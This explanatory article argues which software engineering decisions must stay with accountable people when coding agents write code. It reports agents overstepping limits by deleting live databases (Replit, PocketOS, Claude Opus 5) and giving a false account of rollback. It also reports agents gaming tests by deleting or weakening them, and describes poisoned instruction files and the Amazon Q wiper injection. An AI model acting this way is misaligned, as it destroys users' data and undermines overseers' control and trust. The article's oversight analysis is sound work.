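# Which engineering decisions must stay with people when AI agents write the code

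## What is a non-delegable decision in software engineering?

A non-delegable decision is one that an organisation's rules reserve for a person, even if an AI system helped prepare it. In software engineering, the usual candidates are deploying a new version, changing a person's or program's permissions, giving out passwords and keys, and accepting changes to the code that protects a system. Software teams have long wanted a second reviewer for such decisions, but until recently nobody had to specify that the reviewer be human.

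A coding agent is an AI system that edits code, runs commands and uses developer tools over many steps, so an engineer can describe a task in a few sentences and come back to a finished change. Several large software companies report that AI writes most of their new code. Google's chief executive put the share at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn (Pichai, 2026, *Cloud Next '26*). Snap claimed at least 65% in the same month, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the US securities regulator that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026.

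All three figures are self-reported, and they do not measure the same thing. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic's filing does not define a "contribution" or state how much of the code reaches live use without human retouching. An earlier figure, from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, has a clearer method and attributes to Claude more than 80% of the lines that the company merged into its live code in May 2026. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that nobody has a figure for the whole industry. Pichai's number matters less here than his description of the code as AI-generated "and approved by engineers", because a company can delegate nearly all of the writing while its engineers keep all of the approval.

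### From request to live system

A software change goes through five steps before customers can use it: writing, review, approval, merge and deployment. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide for companies that use its coding agent (SDLC stands for software development lifecycle), includes a worked example from an insurer. Staff who answer the phones spend about a third of their call time on customers asking where their claim is, so someone in claims operations wants the customer portal to show this instead. Because Anthropic sells the agent, the guide is evidence of what the tools can do and where one supplier advises stopping them, but weak evidence of what most companies do.

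Before any code exists, the agent questions the employee about scope and constraints and drafts a short statement of the request. Once a product owner (the person who decides what the product should do) has accepted that statement, the agent drafts a specification and then a plan. In the plan for the claims feature, the agent lists the files that will change, the order of work and the tests that would prove the feature works. It also flags as a risk that an older system behind the portal accepts only 50 requests a second, so the new panel has to store recent answers. An engineer accepts the plan or sends it back, and the agent's planning mode keeps the agent from editing anything until she accepts.

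The agent then edits files, runs the tests, reads the failures and tries again until every test passes. Anthropic recommends blocking it from editing the test files while it fixes a bug, because it could otherwise make a failing test pass by changing the test and leaving the bug in place. The result is a pull request, a set of proposed code changes that are reviewed before being merged into the shared code.

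Review means reading and testing a change to judge it, and a person or an AI system can do it. In Anthropic's example, an AI reviewer checks every pull request in three passes, for bugs, security flaws and departures from the plan, and ranks its findings by severity. The agent that wrote the change can then respond to the comments and push fixes. Approval is the recorded decision to accept the change. In the example, a code owner makes this decision, whatever the AI reviewer finds. A code owner is a person or team listed in a file in the repository (the project's store of code) as responsible for certain paths. The agent that wrote the change cannot approve it, in keeping with separation of duties, the rule that no one party may both make a consequential change and approve it. An organisation can also let an AI reviewer's approval count towards the merge, which makes it an automated approval.

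The merge adds the accepted change to the shared code. That code usually sits on a protected branch, which the hosting platform lets nobody change until the pull request meets set conditions. Typical conditions are a code owner's approval and required checks, which are automated tests that must pass. A coding agent can fix whatever fails until the pull request lacks only the approval.

Deployment puts the new version into use in the live system, and Anthropic's advice on it varies with the setting. The agent may deploy freely on the developers' own systems. For the live system, the agent prepares the release, a named release manager authorises it, and a small script blocks deployment without that authorisation. The agent has work to do at all five steps, and the organisation chooses whether to let it make the final decision at any of them.

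### Four roles around one change

A software change involves four roles: someone prepares the change, someone advises on it, someone decides whether it goes ahead, and a person or a machine carries out the decision. People who say "the AI handles our releases" or "an engineer signs off on everything" are usually treating these roles as one.

Suppose the insurer wants to replace a column of free-text notes in its claims database with a tidier field. A coding agent drafts a change that creates the new field, copies the data across, and deletes the old column. An AI reviewer warns that a monthly report still uses the old column. Marta, the engineer responsible for the database, reads the draft and the warning, has the agent fix the report, and approves the change. A script runs it at two in the morning, when few customers are online.

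Software prepared the change, advised Marta on it and executed it, but she made the decision. She spent perhaps twenty minutes deciding whether the notes column would still exist the next morning. The draft had no effect on the database until she accepted it, she could have overruled the warning, and the script would have run whatever she approved, good or bad.

Execution is safe to delegate only if the change that runs is the one Marta read. If the copy fails halfway and the script stops, her decision stands and somebody has to look at the failure. If a coding agent instead rewrites the change so that the copy succeeds, it has made a decision of its own, and what runs is no longer what Marta approved.

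People can also make a decision in advance. In Anthropic's guide, an agent triggers a rollback to the previous version when errors after a deployment rise more than three standard deviations above normal. No one approves the rollback when it happens, but the decision is still the engineers', because they set the threshold and approved the procedure beforehand for all such cases. This works because a plain script, not an AI model, computes the error rate, and because the engineers have rehearsed the rollback. A rule that "the agent may deploy whenever it judges the release ready" is also set in advance, but it leaves the decision to the agent.

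OpenAI describes the same division in its own research. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that agents were taking on increasingly complex work, while people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems".

### Accountability and skill

The deciding role stays with a person so that someone is accountable for the decision. An accountable person is a named individual who has the authority to decide, whom others can ask to explain the decision, and who answers for the result. Accountability requires both the authority and the duty to answer. An engineer who has to explain an outage after a release she had no power to refuse is a scapegoat, and a manager who can release anything without being questioned is not accountable either.

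An organisation can give a coding agent the authority to merge or deploy code, but it is harder to give it the duty to answer for the result. Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out in *Agentic process evidence* that controls such as code review rely on an author who can be questioned later about what they did and why. Once an agent's session ends, there is no such author to question. The commit, the saved record of the change, shows what changed in the code, but not which model did the work, which tools it used, or whether anyone was accountable for the outcome.

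Keeping a transcript of the agent's session would help an investigator work out why a change went ahead. The software around an agent often records its prompts, tool calls and replies already, and Kainan and Hershman propose a related measure, a signed record that ties each session to the commit it affected. An investigator could load the transcript into a fresh session and ask for an explanation. But that session did not make the decision, so its explanation would be a reconstruction from the log, as any other reader's would be.

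Someone who answers for a result must also face consequences for it, as well as explain it. Marta has to repair the database, and she may lose her job or her authority to approve such changes. A session that closed last Tuesday can't face any of these consequences. An agent that ran for years with a perfect memory would give better explanations, but it would still have no job to lose. The organisation could withdraw its access, but that is closer to replacing a faulty part, and a person would still have to answer for letting it act. An agent's inability to face consequences seems a stronger reason to keep a decision with a person than the short life of a session, which engineers could lengthen.

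Kainan and Hershman's design fits this reading. Their record must include an accountable owner, identified by a person's login or email address, while the agent's name and model are optional. Both work at JFrog, a software company, and their paper describes the design but doesn't report any use of it in practice.

This holds even if the agent is good at its job. An AI reviewer may well find more bugs than the person who approves the change. Anthropic analysed past outages and other failures on claude.ai, its public service, and found that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them before they reached users. Engineers whom the company ranks among the best in the world at building such systems had missed those bugs. This was a company's retrospective test of its own product. Even if the estimate is right, about two thirds of the bugs would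 still have gone through, and when one of them brings the service down, the company needs somebody who can explain why the change went out.

The case for reserving a decision for people should not rest on their being better at finding mistakes. A rule based on that advantage would need revising every few months as agents improve, and would expire once people lost the advantage. OpenAI's November 2026 follow-up, *Research acceleration*, estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. Success also varied widely by type of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

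Keeping people in the deciding role slows the work. Anthropic now describes human code review as a bottleneck in its own work. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports the company's finding that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, which includes instructions and feedback as well as approvals. The list of decisions reserved for people has to be short, because an organisation that reserves every decision will either lose much of the speed it adopted agents for or have people approving work without looking at it.

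### Custom and mechanism

Writing the list down does not ensure that people follow it, and many companies have not written one. In a 2026 LeadDev survey of 377 software specialists in the United States and Europe, only 14% reported clear, consistently applied rules for reviewing AI-generated code, according to Inc. Russia.

Habit gets people to follow approval rules fairly well. A new engineer learns that nobody touches the claims database without asking Marta, and would be embarrassed to break that rule. An agent gets the same rule from a text file that it reads during a session. Anthropic acknowledges that such packaged instructions are advisory, meaning they make an agent likely to apply a policy but don't force it to. As Kainan and Hershman observe, a session that never loaded the file still produces a commit, and the commit does not show whether the policy was in force.

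The stronger option is a hook, a script that runs before the agent acts and can allow the action, block it, or pause it until a person approves. Anthropic's sample hook for live deployments is a few lines long. It blocks any command containing both "deploy" and "production" if the release approval variable is empty. Administrators can install hooks like this where individual engineers cannot switch them off.

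The sample is a teaching example with obvious gaps, and a serious version would do more. A deployment command that lacked either word would get through, and the script checks that the variable is not empty but doesn't check who filled it. Kainan and Hershman have a broader worry, which is that a hook of this kind runs inside the software that surrounds the agent, where a hostile instruction or a misbehaving agent can affect it. They would put the decision to accept or refuse on the delivery platform, at the merge, the release or the deployment. A protected branch that requires a code owner's approval is one such control.

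A rule kept by custom holds as long as everyone who could break it knows and follows it. A system can instead enforce a rule by blocking an action until someone meets a condition. This works even if everyone involved has forgotten the rule, but it enforces only what the condition covers.

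## Which actions should always need an accountable person?

A system can hold an action for a person only if somebody has first described that action in terms a script can check. "Anything important" is useless for this purpose, because engineers disagree about what is important, and an agent may read the phrase in whatever way lets it finish the task. An organisation can get to a usable list by asking five questions about each action an agent might take:

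- Would it be too late to undo the action by the time anyone noticed a mistake?
- Would the harm spread to many people or systems?
- Does the action expose confidential data?
- Does it act directly on someone outside the organisation, for instance by charging a card or cancelling a booking?
- Does it loosen the controls that govern later actions?

Undoing an action is often harder than it looks. Restoring the previous version of a program takes minutes, but it doesn't reverse what the faulty version did. If that version sent wrong invoices to 3,000 customers, they still have the invoices. Exposed data is the extreme case, since an engineer can replace a leaked password within the hour but can't take back a customer list that a stranger has seen.

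Actions that affect outsiders need a separate test because outsiders never agreed to the agent's involvement and often can't see what it did. In August 2026 a user in Australia asked an AI assistant to book gym classes, and it reserved them further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). The harm was small, but the user had no right to accept it on the other customer's behalf, and a confirmation prompt would have prevented it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, responded by advising people to review and approve what their agents do.

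A workable rule is to require an accountable person for any action that loosens a control or exposes confidential data. The rule also covers any action that nobody can undo in time, if its harm would spread widely or fall on outsiders. An action doesn't need a person just because it is irreversible, since some permanent losses are harmless, such as an agent deleting its own scratch file.

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend a similar scheme, which classifies an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The five questions leave out likelihood because estimates of how likely an agent is to make a mistake vary by model and task, change from month to month, and are least reliable for rare disasters, which matter most here.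 The drawback is that a person will sometimes have to approve an action that the agent would have got right.

### Why changes to controls matter most

A control is anything that determines who may act, what must pass a check first, or what gets logged. A mistake in a control removes protection from every later action, whereas a mistake in an ordinary change causes only its own damage.

Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose agents at a company make 200 changes a week to the live system, 1% of them are faulty, and a check stops 90% of the faulty ones. If an agent switches off that check by mistake and nobody notices for ten weeks, the number of extra faulty changes that get through is

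200 × 0.01 × 0.9 × 10 = 18.

An ordinary faulty change adds one. The last number in the multiplication accounts for most of the damage, because a missing control is hard to notice. An outage alerts an engineer within minutes, while an overly broad permission breaks nothing and may even make everyone's work easier. The calculation also assumes that faults arrive at random, but an attacker who found the gap would choose the worst change to send through it.

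In one scenario from the agencies' guidance, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the insider has no authority over the logs. The patch is harmless, but the company has lost the logs that investigators would need to find out what else the insider did. The agencies advise organisations to hold any request to delete logs until a person has approved it.

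Every change affects later ones, so without limits this test would cover all of software engineering. It should apply only to changes that let someone do more, skip a check, or leave less of a record. Tightening a control is usually safe to automate, and the agencies recommend automatic restrictions on an agent that starts behaving unexpectedly. But removing a permission that the live payment service uses every second would cause an outage, so an organisation should treat and test that change as a deployment.

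### Deployment

Under the undo test, deployments range from irreversible to almost fully reversible. In a staged release, the new version goes to perhaps 1% of customers, and a script compares their error rate with everyone else's. If the rate rises past a threshold, the script restores the old version, so a fault affects few people, and only briefly. As with any rollback that engineers have approved beforehand, nobody needs to be present at release time.

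Rolling back a program does not undo a data migration, which changes how a database stores its records. Marta's change to the insurer's claims database deletes a column of notes. If the new version of the portal malfunctions, a rollback restores the old program, which then tries to read a column that no longer exists. A backup may help, but restoring last night's copy loses today's claims.

Engineers can often reduce how much of a change needs a person. The agent could add the new field, copy the notes across, and leave the old column alone for a month while the portal uses the new field. Each of these steps is reversible. Only deleting the old column has to wait for Marta, and by then she has a month of evidence that nothing still reads it.

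The best-known failure of this kind came in July 2025, when an agent built by Replit, a company whose service lets people create software by describing it, deleted a live database. The user, Jason Lemkin, had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. According to SFist (2025), he had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them. He had not authorised the deletion, but the agent was technically able to delete the data, and the only safeguard was written instructions.

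Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" and offered Lemkin a refund. The agent had told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data himself, and in a post reproduced by LatestLY he wrote that the rollback had worked. Replit then began separating development databases from live ones automatically and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act, two measures that work whether or not the agent follows instructions.

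A year later, a stronger model made much the same error. In July 2026, SecurityLab, a Russian news site, reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a developer's live database for a test database and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data. The site treated the incident as a warning about unlimited permissions.

### Permission changes

An organisation should have a person decide whether to widen an agent's permissions, even if it reserves few other decisions for people, because an agent that can widen its own permissions can allow itself to take any other action on the list. The agencies go further and advise barring agents from changing their own privileges at all. A person should also decide whether an agent may write to a live database or add other accounts to an administrators' group.

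Some permission changes are routine enough for software to handle. For example, a developer's agent might need to read a test system's logs for an afternoon. A script can grant this access on request if the security team has already approved that kind of access, with a fixed scope, and it expires automatically. A script can also remove access that nobody has used for 90 days, as long as the owner gets a warning first.

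The dispute over an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, is about permissions. In December 2025, engineers there let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, resolve a problem without stepping in. A 13-hour interruption followed, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, which relays a Financial Times report based on four unnamed people familiar with the matter. Kiro had deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, according to The Decoder's account of the same report. The newspaper's sources also claimed that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them, with the same permissions. The Decoder added that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

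Amazon rejects this account. It says the interruption happened because somebody had misconfigured a role, which is a set of permissions, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool or with a person typing commands. It says the disruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the problem. It calls the Financial Times' claim of a second outage affecting AWS "entirely false". Amazon told Reuters that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence and that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them.

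Neither account is ideal evidence, because the newspaper's sources are anonymous and Amazon sells both the cloud service and the agent. But they agree that an agent was at work and that access was broader than it should have been, which are the facts that matter for deciding which actions to reserve for people. Amazon's strongest point is that a person with the same role could have done the same damage. That is a good reason to have an accountable person grant such roles, whether a person or an agent will use them. Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which The Decoder finds hard to reconcile with blaming user error. The two seem consistent to me only in the sense that a missing review is also an error, though one made by the organisation rather than the engineer.

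### Access to secrets

Giving an agent a secret amounts to approving everything the secret unlocks. A password for the live customer database exposes every record in it, and a payment provider's key may allow refunds to any card. Nobody will review each use afterwards, so a person has to decide whether to give the agent the secret.

A test credential can be harmless. Suppose a script issues a password that works for one hour on a separate system filled with invented customers. If the agent leaks it, whoever finds it gets at most an hour's access to invented data. A person doesn't need to approve each credential like this, provided that someone has checked that the test system is separate.

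In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The company was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was fixing a credential mismatch in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. In an unrelated file, it found a token for Railway, the company's cloud provider, and used it to delete the storage volume that held both the live database and its backups in nine seconds, according to The Zambian Observer's *AI Coding Agent Wipes Startup’s Production Database in 9 Seconds*.

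Railway's system carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation, Jacobs reported in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The newest surviving backup was three months old, and the company's founder, Jer Crane, rebuilt the bookings made since then from payment histories, calendars and emails. Meanwhile, customers arrived at some car rental firms that had no record of their reservations, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

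These reports all rely on Crane's own posts, so they count as one source, and they differ on details. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) describes the task as routine infrastructure work and says the company gave the agent access through a key, while The Zambian Observer says the agent found a token by itself. This difference matters for blame. If the company provided the key, someone decided to grant access, perhaps without considering what else the key allowed. If the agent found the token in a file, nobody decided whether it should be used this way, and the last human decision was to create a powerful token and leave it there.

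Crane blamed the industry more than the model, because companies were connecting agents to live systems faster than they were building protections. He also asked the agent to explain itself and published its reply, which listed the rules it had broken. Like any such explanation, the reply is a reconstruction and does not establish who allowed what. It would help to have a record of who created the token, for what purpose, and why it could delete live data.

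### Approving security-sensitive changes

The fourth class is accepting changes to code that protects the rest of the system. It includes authentication code, which checks who is logging in, because a fault there lets strangers act as customers. It includes cryptography because broken encryption usually looks the same as working encryption, so the tests may pass while anyone with the right tools can read the data. It also includes payment code because that code handles money belonging to people outside the organization.

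A less obvious case is the build pipeline, the series of scripts that turns source code into a running version. These scripts often run automatically with access to passwords and deployment tools, so a changed line can do things that its author has no permission to do directly. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for developers, calls for explicit human review whenever an agent edits a pipeline or a script that runs when someone installs a package.

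The text files that contain a coding agent's instructions are newer and look like documentation. OWASP warns that an attacker who can change them controls everything the agent generates afterwards. An instruction to skip input checks in one folder would affect every future change there, and the agent could add such an instruction itself.

In 2025, an attacker used a pull request to put data-wiping instructions into Amazon's coding extension, which then went out to nearly a million developers, according to Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Cycode sells security software and has an interest in alarming figures, and reaching a million developers does not mean wiping a million machines. OWASP (2025) cites the same case, Amazon Q, as its example of tool misuse. A person or an automated process had to accept the change before it went out, and that approval mattered more than any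 later decision by an individual developer.

Changes to tests should also need an accountable person, at least when an agent removes one. OWASP has found that agents get a failing build to pass by deleting the test or weakening what it checks. Deleting a test loosens a control, because the next person to break that feature will get no warning.

Many changes in sensitive areas need no special care. An agent that corrects the spelling in "Your pasword is wrong" is editing the login page, but nobody's account is at risk. The same is true of adding a test or clarifying a comment. However, a rule based on file locations treats the spelling fix the same as a change to the password check, and a rule that leaves the distinction to the agent relies on the agent being right. Requiring a person to approve both adds a minute to each spelling fix, which seems reasonable in a folder that rarely changes.

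### Twelve actions

The table applies the five questions to twelve actions. A "yes" counts towards reserving the action for a person.

| Action | Too late to undo? | Wide harm? | Exposes data? | Acts on outsiders? | Loosens controls? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to 1% of customers, with automatic rollback | No | No | No | No | No | Software, within limits that people set |
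| Delete an old column from the live database | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Person |
| Email every customer | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Person |
| Let an agent write to the live database | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Person |
| Remove access unused for 90 days | No | No | No | No | No | Software, after a warning |
| Give an agent the live payment key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Person |
| Issue a one-hour credential for a separate test system | No | No | No | No | No | Software |
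| Change how the login code checks passwords | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Person |
| Edit a build script or an agent's instruction file | No | Yes | Possibly | No | Yes | Person |
| Delete a failing test | No | No | No | No | Yes | Person |
| Update a third-party library | Depends | Depends | Depends | No | Depends | Depends on the library |
| Change one line of configuration | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends on the setting |

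Library updates are hard to judge because a developer sees only a changed version number. The new version may contain thousands of lines that nobody in the organisation wrote, and some packages run a script as soon as a machine installs them. Waiting is also risky, since many updates close a known security hole. OWASP advises treating packages less than 30 days old with suspicion and keeping an internal list of approved ones. This suggests letting software accept a small update to a package already on the approved list once the update has been public for a set time and the tests pass. A person should decide on new packages and on any update that adds an install script or affects login or encryption. A person should also decide when an urgent security fix has to skip the waiting period.

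The risk of a configuration change doesn't depend on how many lines it touches. Raising a timeout from 30 to 45 seconds might slow a page down, while changing "login required" from true to false opens the whole service to anyone. An organisation therefore has to list the dangerous settings by name. It will miss some, so a sensible default is to send changes to unlisted settings to a person until somebody has classified those settings.

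The table's row on short-lived test credentials depends on the test system being separate from live data. In its later account, the PocketOS agent said it had assumed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. Because a system's label doesn't prove what the system can reach, somebody has to test the separation, for example by trying to reach live data with a test credential and confirming that the attempt fails.

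The agent should not fill in such a table. The cyber agencies want system designers or operators to decide when an action needs human approval. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* gives a technical reason: a language model that classifies requests also reads any text that comes with them, and an attacker can write that text to make a dangerous request look routine. AWS recommends that fixed rules decide, with a model's classification as an optional input that the rules check again.

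### What the published lists reserve

CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, released joint guidance with its partners on 1 May. The guidance is mostly about what agents do in running systems and hardly mentions code review. CISA and its partners call for a person's approval before an agent resets a system, sends data out over the network or deletes critical records. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An organisation that followed this advice strictly would have few high-impact actions to approve, so the approval rules seem more like a safeguard for organisations that use agents for riskier tasks.

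OWASP's cheat sheet, which covers code, is the strictest of the lists. It requires a developer to explicitly approve every AI-generated change before it merges, and an AI reviewer's approval does not count as a substitute. It also calls for closer attention to pipelines, package scripts, instruction files and altered tests.

AWS has published two lists that differ in emphasis. Under its guidance on critical decisions, which covers agents in general, reading data needs no approval, low-risk writes need one reviewer, and financial transactions, deleting data and messaging outsiders need something stricter. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* covers coding agents. It calls for a person's approval on most pull requests, especially those touching security-sensitive code or code whose failure would spread, and for a final sign-off before each deployment to the live system. AWS accepts that automated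 checks alone may be enough for many low-risk changes, and expects more changes to qualify as the tools mature.

All of this is advice, not binding in the way a security standard or a law can be. The lists agree most clearly on destructive actions, which is unsurprising after the events of 2025. They differ on ordinary code. OWASP would have a developer approve the spelling correction on the login page, while AWS might let it through. AWS is concerned about what it calls consent fatigue, in which reviewers who see too many requests start approving by reflex. Because of this, OWASP's broader rule could give weaker protection in a company whose agents open dozens of pull requests in an afternoon. In a small team with a handful of changes a day, the rule adds almost no work.

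The agencies and OWASP also differ on actions with moderate stakes. The agencies suggest that several agents approve these together, and they add a person only when the stakes are high. For code, OWASP does not let joint approval by agents replace a person's approval.

For secrets, the lists rely more on limiting access than on requiring approval. The agencies recommend giving an agent credentials only when it needs them and having them expire when the job is done. OWASP advises keeping live credentials out of the development environment altogether, though it also wants an approval step before agents in the build pipeline can reach sensitive resources. Limiting access is probably the right emphasis because it doesn't depend on a reviewer, who will usually say yes when an agent requests a password late in the day.

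AWS also describes a form of advance approval it calls a persistent trust grant. A reviewer approves a pattern once, and later actions that match it go ahead without another approval. AWS wants each grant tied to a specific command or resource, such as restarting the report server. It rules out grants that cover every future action of a given type, because the agent would then be making the decision.

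### Will better agents make the list obsolete?

The strongest argument against a fixed list is that it would still reflect a judgement about today's agents after agents had improved. If next year's agent makes a serious mistake once in a million deployments and a tired engineer makes one in ten thousand, insisting on the engineer wastes time and may add errors. The common comparison of agents to junior engineers supports the same argument. *AI agents can only be trusted as Junior Engineers*, a *TechRadar* opinion piece by a director at a software-quality company, argues that an agent should earn access to live systems as a graduate would. Since graduates get promoted, on that reasoning the list should shrink to nothing.

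An agent's record should count when an organisation decides how much routine work to let through, and the agencies recommend widening an agent's autonomy in steps and reducing it again after failures. But a better record doesn't change the consequences of a mistake. If an agent deletes a database, the database is just as gone even if the agent had been right 999,999 times before. A promoted engineer also takes on more responsibility along with the access, which an agent can't do.

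The incidents also give some reason for caution. Claude Opus 5 was a newer model than the one at PocketOS, yet both reportedly confused a test system with a live one, so better models had not eliminated this kind of mistake by the summer of 2026. We can't tell from these incidents whether the error rate is rising or falling, because they are a few cases that made the news and there is no count of the many times agents got it right.

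A list can also go out of date when new kinds of risky action appear. Few engineers would have thought of reserving changes to an agent's instruction file for a person before coding agents read such files. The PocketOS agent's instructions, as it quoted them, prohibited destructive commands in git, the tool that keeps the history of the code. The agent made the deletion through the cloud provider's interface, which the rule didn't mention. More capable agents will find more such routes, so the list has to describe effects, such as deleting live data, and the systems that enforce it have to block those effects whichever route an agent uses.

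Approval lists don't suit some dangers. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to the way Windows lets one folder stand in for another. Asking a person to approve every file deletion would make the agent unusable. Running it in an isolated workspace, with copies of only the files it needs, works better.

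Organisations can keep the five questions and revise the list of actions a few times a year. They can remove an action from the list once engineers have made it less dangerous, for instance by keeping deleted data for 30 days or storing backups where the agent can't reach them. If PocketOS had kept recent backups with a different provider, the nine-second deletion would have disrupted its work for only an afternoon. A company that wants faster agents can build these safeguards without settling how far to trust a new model.

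Changes to controls should be the last actions an agent can take without an accountable person, and perhaps they should always need one. An organisation would decide whether to trust an agent with these changes based on its record, which the organisation knows only through its own checks and logs. An agent that could loosen those checks could affect the evidence for its own reliability, whether or not anything in its training led it to try.

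## Do security standards and laws require a human approver?

Most security standards and laws require an approval before a software change goes live, but few state that a human must give it. Whether an AI approval would be enough depends on the wording. For example, one text refers to "individuals" and another to "functions". Auditors and regulators may also interpret a text more strictly than its wording requires. A company that breaks these standards and laws can fail an audit, lose a contract or pay a fine, so they carry more weight than the published lists of reserved actions.

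### Approval without a named approver

SOC 2 is an audit report that software companies show customers as evidence that they protect data. An independent accountant assesses the company against criteria written by the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. No law requires the report, but customers may. G5 Cyber Security's *COSO* gives the full text of CC8.1, the criterion for software changes, under which a company "authorizes, designs, develops or acquires, configures, documents, tests, approves, and implements changes" to meet its objectives.

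CC8.1 doesn't mention a second reviewer or bar a change's author from approving it. The AICPA supplements each criterion with "points of focus", which for CC8.1 include "Authorizes Changes", according to Cloudaware's *CC8.1 The entity authorizes, designs, develops or acquires, configures, documents, tests, approves*. These points are aids to interpretation, and the AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) states that applying the criteria "requires judgment". EY (2022) reported that the AICPA later updated the points of focus but not the criteria.

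If a company with a SOC 2 report requires a second engineer to approve every change, that rule comes from a control the company wrote itself. The auditor checks a sample of changes for the second approval. If the company let an AI reviewer give that approval without changing the control, it would fail its own control. It could instead rewrite the control to let an AI reviewer approve low-risk changes, and nothing in CC8.1 would rule this out if the auditor found the design sound. Under another criterion, CC1.5, the company must hold individuals accountable for their part in its controls, so someone would still have to answer for how the AI reviewer was set up.

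US federal agencies work from a catalogue of safeguards published by NIST, the US standards institute. Many other organisations adopt the catalogue by choice. Its title is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, but engineers usually call it SP 800-53. Its control on changes, CM-3, requires an organisation to review proposed changes and "approve or disapprove" them after considering their effect on security and privacy, according to CSF Tools' *CM-3*. CM-3 does not specify who approves. The U.S. Department of Education's *Configuration Management Standards* (2025) apply CM-3 to systems where a failure would do moderate or serious harm, but not to those in the lowest class.

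CM-3 also lets the organisation decide which types of change the control covers. An agency could leave out spelling corrections, or let software approve a narrow class of updates. Removing people altogether would be harder, because CM-3 calls for an oversight body that convenes at set times or under set conditions, as a committee does.

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to record, test, assess and approve every change to their computer systems. The detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) require each firm to ensure "the independence of the functions that approve changes" from those that request and carry them out. The Commission requires this separation to prevent conflicts of interest and keep the assessment objective. The rule covers all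 changes, however small, although firms may apply it in proportion to their size and risk.

A function is a part of the organisation with a certain job, so the rule doesn't require a particular person to approve anything. It can also disqualify someone from approving a change. Marta had told the agent to fix the monthly report before she approved the change to the claims database, so she had requested part of what she approved. If her insurer is in the EU, a supervisor could object to that even though she read every line.

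The approving function could in principle use an AI reviewer. But the reviewer is not independent of the developers if they write its instructions or can edit them. Another function, such as the security team, would have to control the reviewer and decide in advance what it may accept. DORA also makes a firm's management body ultimately responsible for these risks, whatever tools the firm uses.

The European Commission also requires firms to give each staff member a unique account and to keep users identifiable for everything they do. An agent that works through an engineer's account undermines this, because the log shows her name for actions she didn't take. In an emergency, a firm can use a separate procedure with its own safeguards, but it has to document, assess and approve the change afterwards.

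### Rules that name individuals

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to businesses that handle card payments. It binds them through contracts with banks and card companies, not through legislation. The current version is 4.0.1, according to *PCI DSS v4.0 to v4.0.1 Summary of Changes* from the PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the standard.

Requirement 6.2.3.1 comes closest to what many engineers mean by code review. Under the text reproduced in WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software*, the reviewers in a manual review before release must be "individuals other than the originating code author" who know how to review code and write it securely, and management must review and approve the change. The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1* explains that "management" can mean a person with formal accountability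 for releases who neither wrote nor reviewed the change. A manual review therefore involves an author, a reviewer and an approver, so two people are still needed if a coding agent is the author.

The conditions in 6.2.3.1 apply only to manual review. The parent requirement allows manual review, automated review or both, as WithPCI notes, so a business that relies entirely on automated review doesn't have to meet them. It could therefore avoid the rule about reviewers' skills by removing people from its reviews. An AI reviewer seems to count as automated, although whoever wrote the clause was probably thinking of scanners that look for known flaws.

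Even if review is automated, Requirement 6.5.1 separately requires documented approval by "authorized parties" for changes to live systems. Unlike "individuals", "parties" could literally include software, but an assessor would presumably still ask who had authorised the software.

The phrase "originating code author" is also ambiguous when an agent writes the code. Suppose an engineer asks an agent for a new refund page. If the agent is the author, the engineer is a different individual and may review the page, but she may not if she counts as the author because the page was her idea. The second reading is safer, since a dishonest engineer could otherwise ask for a back door and review it herself.

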